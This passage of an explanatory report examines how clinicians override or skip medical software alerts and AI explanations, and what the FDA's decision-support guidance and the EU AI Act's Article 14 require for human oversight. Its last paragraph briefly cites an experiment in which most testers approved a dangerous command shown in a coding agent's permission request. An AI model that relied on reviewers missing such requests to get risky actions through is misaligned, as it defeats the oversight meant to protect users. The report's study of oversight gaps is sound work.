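Suppose a hospital sends 1,000 alerts. If they are pop-ups, each takes a doctor 15 seconds, including the time to return to the interrupted task, and doctors read half of them. If they are optional notices, doctors open and read 5 percent, at 15 seconds each, and the rest take no time. The pop-ups take 250 minutes in total and the notices take 12.5, a difference of 237.5 minutes. The table shows what doctors gain from the extra time at the three levels of accuracy used earlier.

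| Positive predictive value | Correct alerts read as pop-ups | Correct alerts read as notices | Extra time per additional correct alert read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 310 | 31 | 51 s |
| 14% | 70 | 7 | 3 min 46 s |
| 1.6% | 8 | 0.8 | 33 min |

Most hospitals would spend 51 seconds to get a doctor to read a correct warning about a dangerous drug, but few would spend 33 minutes to get a doctor to read a correct reminder about a routine vaccine, especially since the doctor may read it and not act on it.

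Two assumptions in the calculation favor the pop-up. The first is that doctors open notices at random, but the clinicians who used the first AI Consult asked for help mainly in harder cases. If doctors can tell which notices deserve a click, optional displays do better than the table suggests. The second is that doctors read half of the pop-ups, however accurate the pop-ups are. If doctors respond to false alarms by closing pop-ups unread, the figures in the bottom row get worse.

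Penda's colors are meant to force clinicians to read advice only when it is most likely to matter, and they do separate good care from bad to some extent. The reviewing physicians found treatment errors in 68 percent of visits where the last treatment check was red, 54 percent where it was yellow and 34 percent where it was green. But clinicians were free to leave yellow advice unread, and more than half of the yellow visits contained a treatment error.

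Turning yellow advice into pop-ups would show clinicians more of those errors and interrupt them much more often. Penda had already interrupted clinicians too often during testing, when red alerts kept firing because patients' histories were missing details. The requests for more detail were reasonable, but clinicians would have had to change how they wrote notes drastically to meet them all, so Penda relaxed the rule.

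## When unread explanations cause harm and when they do not

One view is that skipping the reasons given with an alert or a score is a sensible response to advice that is mostly irrelevant, since checking takes time. Xie and colleagues count verification work among the burdens that hospital software places on nurses, alongside alerts that call for no action. The other view is that the person is there to act on correct warnings and catch the software's mistakes, and can't do either reliably without looking at the reasons. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) write in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* that rising override rates have led to concern about patient safety.

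Both views can be right about the same doctor, because a habit of overriding alerts saves time on most of them but does harm on a few. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms can create this habit, so that clinicians also miss the alerts that could prevent harm.

### Overrides that experts consider appropriate

Experts can judge whether overriding an alert was appropriate by comparing the alert with the patient's chart. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, two pharmacists reviewed 2,448 alerts that clinicians in six intensive care units had overridden between July 2016 and April 2017. They used criteria set in advance for each kind of alert, such as whether the patient had already taken the drug without a bad reaction, and judged 82 percent of the overrides appropriate.

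Many of these alerts were wrong in ways a clinician could recognize at once. Some warned that a patient would be on two anticoagulants when the clinician was stopping one to start the other. Others warned of an allergy to acetaminophen, a common painkiller. Of 99 overridden acetaminophen alerts, only 10 involved a recorded allergy to acetaminophen alone. In the rest, the record listed a reaction to a pill that combined acetaminophen with another drug, such as the opioid oxycodone.

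Reviewers elsewhere have reached very different figures.

| Alerts | Setting | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney function, advising a different dose | Hospital inpatients, 2017–2018 | 90.5% |
| Five kinds of drug alert | Boston intensive care units | 82% |
| Kidney function, advising against the drug | Hospital inpatients, 2017–2018 | 76.5% |
| Drug interactions | Primary care practices linked to two Harvard hospitals | 68% |
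| Several kinds of drug alert | A US teaching hospital, over three years | About 60% |
| Kidney function | Outpatients | 29% |

The primary care figure comes from *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, which sampled eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, so the figure may not be typical. The practices had already screened out many unimportant alerts, and clinicians accepted 40 percent of the rest. More than a quarter of the inappropriate overrides put the patient at risk of a sharp drop in blood pressure.

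Averages like these hide large differences between kinds of alert. AHRQ PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019), a US health agency's summary of the teaching hospital's results, reports that nearly all overrides of duplicate-drug and allergy alerts were appropriate, but most overrides of alerts about age or kidney function were not. For alerts suggesting a different drug because of poor kidney function, only 2.2 percent of overrides were appropriate. A doctor at that hospital who skipped every duplicate-drug alert would almost never have made a mistake, but skipping every kidney alert would have been dangerous.

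The share of kidney alert overrides that were appropriate ranged from 2.2 percent at the teaching hospital, which had built its own system, to 90.5 percent in the inpatient system. The subject of an alert therefore does not determine whether it is safe to skip, and the accuracy of the rule behind it probably matters more. In the inpatient system, reviewers thought only 12.5 percent of the dose alerts should have appeared. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* found that 29 percent of overrides were appropriate. In most of those, the patient's kidney function had dipped only temporarily below the drug's threshold.

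A high share of appropriate overrides doesn't show that clinicians were using their judgment. Clinicians overrode every one of the 37,100 dose alerts in the inpatient system during the year, so a program that closed each pop-up automatically would have had the same share of appropriate overrides, 90.5 percent. Conversely, the share can be low even when clinicians respond very well to alerts. In the Boston intensive care units, clinicians accepted more than 97 percent of the alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients, yet reviewers judged 18 of the 21 overrides they examined inappropriate.

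Clinicians are not always right when they say an alert is wrong. At one institution, reviewers checked alert overrides for which clinicians had given the reason "Inaccurate warning". The reviewers agreed with 40 of 48 overrides for allergy alerts and none of 15 for drug interaction alerts.

### Injuries after inappropriate overrides

The Boston researchers also looked for adverse drug events, which are injuries caused by a medication. Patients received the drug after 1,636 of the overridden alerts. Reviewers examined the charts without knowing whether the pharmacists had judged the override appropriate, and found 56 possible or definite adverse events. The rate was 16.5 per 100 alerts after inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 after appropriate ones. After adjusting for age, sex and severity of illness, the researchers still found that the odds of an event were about six times as high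 after an inappropriate override as after an appropriate one.

This is the most direct evidence for the second view, but it is weaker than the sixfold difference suggests. Reviewers rated only four of the 56 events as definitely due to the drug. Thirty-six of the 56 were cases of QT prolongation, a delay in the heart's electrical recovery that can lead to a dangerous rhythm, and the researchers counted any reading above 500 milliseconds as an event. The pharmacists' criteria for judging overrides also included the patient's QT reading before treatment. Patients whose readings were already high were therefore more likely to have an override judged inappropriate and more likely to exceed 500 milliseconds, even if the new drug had little effect.

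In the only life-threatening event, the patient's reading was 535 milliseconds on admission. A clinician overrode an alert about combining trazodone, a sedating antidepressant, with an HIV drug the patient already took. The patient was also receiving a third drug, for agitation. The patient's heart stopped, and they died a few days later. The reviewers considered a link to the override possible.

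Most of the events also followed overrides that the pharmacists had judged appropriate, because these were much more common than inappropriate ones. The published rates imply that roughly 43 of the 56 events followed appropriate overrides and 13 followed inappropriate ones. An intensive care doctor may, for example, knowingly accept a risk to the heart's rhythm to calm a patient who is pulling out a breathing tube, and rereading the alert would not prevent the resulting harm.

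The inpatient kidney alerts give a similar result with fewer events. Reviewers examined 300 alerts of each kind and found five adverse drug events, four of them due to inappropriate overrides. That is one injury from an inappropriate override for every 150 alerts. If each alert took 8 seconds to read, reading 150 would take 20 minutes of a doctor's time, which most hospitals would accept to prevent an injury.

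So skipping alerts can be a bad policy overall even if it is the right choice for nearly every alert. However, the calculation favors reading because it assumes that a doctor who read the alert would always have changed the order. If reading changed only one dangerous order in ten, preventing an injury would take more than three hours of reading. The true number of injuries per alert may also differ, because the sample contained equal numbers of the two kinds of alert, while dose alerts were about seven times as common in practice.

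None of these reviewers knew whether the clinician had read the alert. Some of the inappropriate overrides probably came from clinicians who closed the alert immediately, and others from clinicians who read it and made a poor decision. The number of injuries that followed inappropriate overrides is therefore closer to an upper limit than an estimate of how many injuries better reading could have prevented.

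Decision support can also help when many people skip its explanations. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies and found that 58 reported better prescribing with alerts. Only 10 reported on patients' health, and seven of those found a benefit. These counts ignore the studies' size and quality, but they are more encouraging than AHRQ PSNet's 2019 comment that alerts had yet to improve clinical outcomes. Deaths also fell on the wards with CONCERN, though, judging from the available log, staff opened its explanation for only a small share of patients. The unread detail may not matter if the one-line warning or colored icon is enough to send a doctor to the bedside.

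### Explanations and unsafe advice

Besides missing a correct warning, people can follow bad advice. Explanations are supposed to help them notice when a recommendation is wrong, but this works only if a doctor looks at the explanation, spots something wrong with it, and rejects the advice because of it.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations*, tested whether doctors look more closely at explanations when the advice is dangerous. In a simulated intensive care room, doctors examined a mannequin, a bedside monitor and a paper chart for each of six patients with sepsis, then chose doses of fluid and noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. A large screen then showed an AI's recommended doses with four explanations, and the doctors could change their prescriptions.

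The explanations were a statement of how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, a predicted change in the patient's risk of dying, the five most important inputs, and the three past cases that had most influenced the model. The researchers had invented the AI and its advice, which for two of the six patients was an extreme overdose or underdose.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the decisions of all 38 doctors in the experiment. The eye-tracking glasses, which counted fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot), worked for 19 of them.

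| Measure | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor would stop the AI's dose if a machine were about to give it | 29% | 83% |
| Doctor asked for a second opinion after seeing the advice | 36% | 57% |
| Average fixations on the whole AI screen | 704 | 962 |
| Average fixations on the explanations | 75 | 94 |

Doctors looked at the screen much more when the advice was unsafe, mostly at the recommendation. Fixations on the explanations rose by about a quarter. This rise was not statistically significant, but Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that 19 doctors were too few to detect a difference of this kind. The experiment gives no good evidence that doctors turned to the explanations for protection, though it can't rule out that they did to some extent.

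Doctors who looked more at the AI were not clearly more or less influenced by it. They also didn't look back at the chart or the monitor more after unsafe advice than after safe advice. They had already examined the patient and chosen a dose, so they most likely compared the AI's number with their own and saw it was far off. An explanation adds little when the doctor already knows roughly what the answer should be.

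The experiment provides less evidence about whether a good explanation would help someone who studied it. For each patient, the four explanations stayed the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so a doctor could not tell from their content which it was. The unsafe doses were also deliberately extreme, and nobody had to hurry. A subtler mistake would be harder to detect by comparing numbers and might give doctors more reason to consult the explanation.

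Even under these favorable conditions, doctors would have let the unsafe dose go ahead in 13 of 76 cases (17 percent). Festor and colleagues report in their abstract that 92 percent of clinicians rejected unsafe advice, but they also count requests for a senior opinion as rejections. Such requests are a safeguard, and junior doctors made them much more often than senior ones. Colleagues can also make decisions worse. In one unsafe case per doctor, a researcher playing the nurse argued against the doctor's decision, and two junior doctors changed their minds and let the unsafe dose through.

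The doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness on average, but a doctor's rating of an explanation was unrelated to how much that doctor had looked at it. Doctors also blinked about twice as often when looking at the AI's screen as when looking at the patient, monitor and chart. People usually blink less when they concentrate, so the doctors may have been reading the screen less closely.

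Explanations can also make bad advice more persuasive. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment outside medicine in which AI advice had more influence when it came with an explanation, whether the explanation was good or poor. People seem to have taken the presence of an explanation as a sign of quality without judging its content. Someone who reacts this way would be safer without the panel. Nagendran and colleagues also cite an experiment in which explanations did not stop clinicians from following deliberately poor recommendations about psychiatric drugs.

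The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues had a better result, but explanations helped more there when they were easy to check. In intensive care, a list of important inputs is not easy to check, because a doctor can see from it that blood pressure influenced the dose but not whether the dose is right.

### The FDA's condition that doctors can review the reasons

Some regulations nevertheless treat the chance to review reasons as a safeguard. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software as medical devices. A 2016 law exempts decision-support software for health professionals if it meets four conditions. The first three concern the data it uses and the kind of advice it gives. Under the fourth, the developer must intend the software to let professionals independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

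The FDA's guidance document *Clinical Decision Support Software* (current version January 29, 2026) explains how the agency interprets these conditions. It recommends that developers describe in plain language what the software is for, what data it needs, and how they built and tested the algorithm. It also recommends that the output include relevant facts about the patient and identify missing or unexpected data. Developers may meet the legal condition in other ways.

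Much of this information can go in the labeling (the documents that accompany a product) rather than on the screen where the doctor makes the decision. The FDA also wants developers to avoid information overload by putting the most useful facts first and making further detail available as appropriate. A short summary with a link to more detail seems to fit that advice, but Dutch GPs rarely clicked on the link when given that design.

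The fourth condition concerns what the software is intended to make possible. The guidance says developers may need to test usability "in some cases", but does not ask them to measure how often professionals look at the reasons once the product is in use. Software could therefore qualify for the exemption even if no doctor ever opened its explanation.

The FDA's examples of software that can qualify include drug-interaction and allergy warnings. Doctors override most of these warnings and often close them within seconds. This doesn't conflict with the condition, because a doctor who dismisses a warning unread is not relying on it. The FDA is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to depend too much on an automated system, either by following its bad advice or by failing to act when it gives no prompt. Making reasons available is meant to reduce that dependence, and does little to stop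 doctors from ignoring correct warnings.

The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth condition, because a professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for its recommendations. For example, software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems from ordinary clinical data may be exempt from the FDA's device requirements, but a version that predicts an event within the next 24 hours would have to meet them before it could be sold. The FDA thus relies more on oversight of the product when it cannot count on the doctor to check the reasons.

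This matches the trauma simulation by Mastrianni and colleagues, in which the AI's recommendation often came too late. But the rule separates urgent decisions from all others, while the usage logs show that people leave reasons unread in ordinary appointments too. A GP renewing a blood-pressure prescription may be short of time because the waiting room is full, even though the decision isn't urgent. The boundary is also unclear, because the FDA moved the limit on time-critical software from the third condition to the fourth without saying when a decision counts as time-critical, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

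### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people responsible for oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override a result. The article ties oversight measures to the system's risks and the setting of its use, but unlike the FDA, it has no separate category for urgent decisions.

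These duties do not apply yet. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a law firm's account of the proposal to amend the Act, lists Article 14 among the requirements whose dates would change. The amendment is now in force, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the date for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III has moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For high-risk AI built into products that the EU already regulates, including medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028, according to Holistic AI's *The EU AI Act's deadline moved to 2027. Yours didn't*. Much of the hospital software covered by Article 14 therefore probably has the later deadline.

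An explanation panel alone does not satisfy Article 14, because a person must also be able to reject the output. A separate article requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This requirement could matter on a hospital ward round, where the junior doctor who sees the alert is often entering a senior doctor's decision, and a clearer explanation would not give the junior doctor the authority to change it.

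A developer can demonstrate that users are able to interpret an output by showing an inspector the screen, the manual and the training materials. Evidence that users do interpret it has to come from people at work, and an inspector who looked only at the screen could easily be misled. In the NHGDoc trial, the heart-failure advice was one click away in every practice with the new module, but hardly anyone opened it.

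Even a record of every time someone opened an explanation would not show that oversight worked. The intensive care doctors stopped 83 percent of the unsafe doses without clearly paying more attention to the explanations. In Anthropic's experiment with its coding agent, most testers approved a dangerous command that was plainly visible in the permission request. Both groups had the information they needed in front of them, but the doctors had also worked out their own answer first, and the number on the screen contradicted it.
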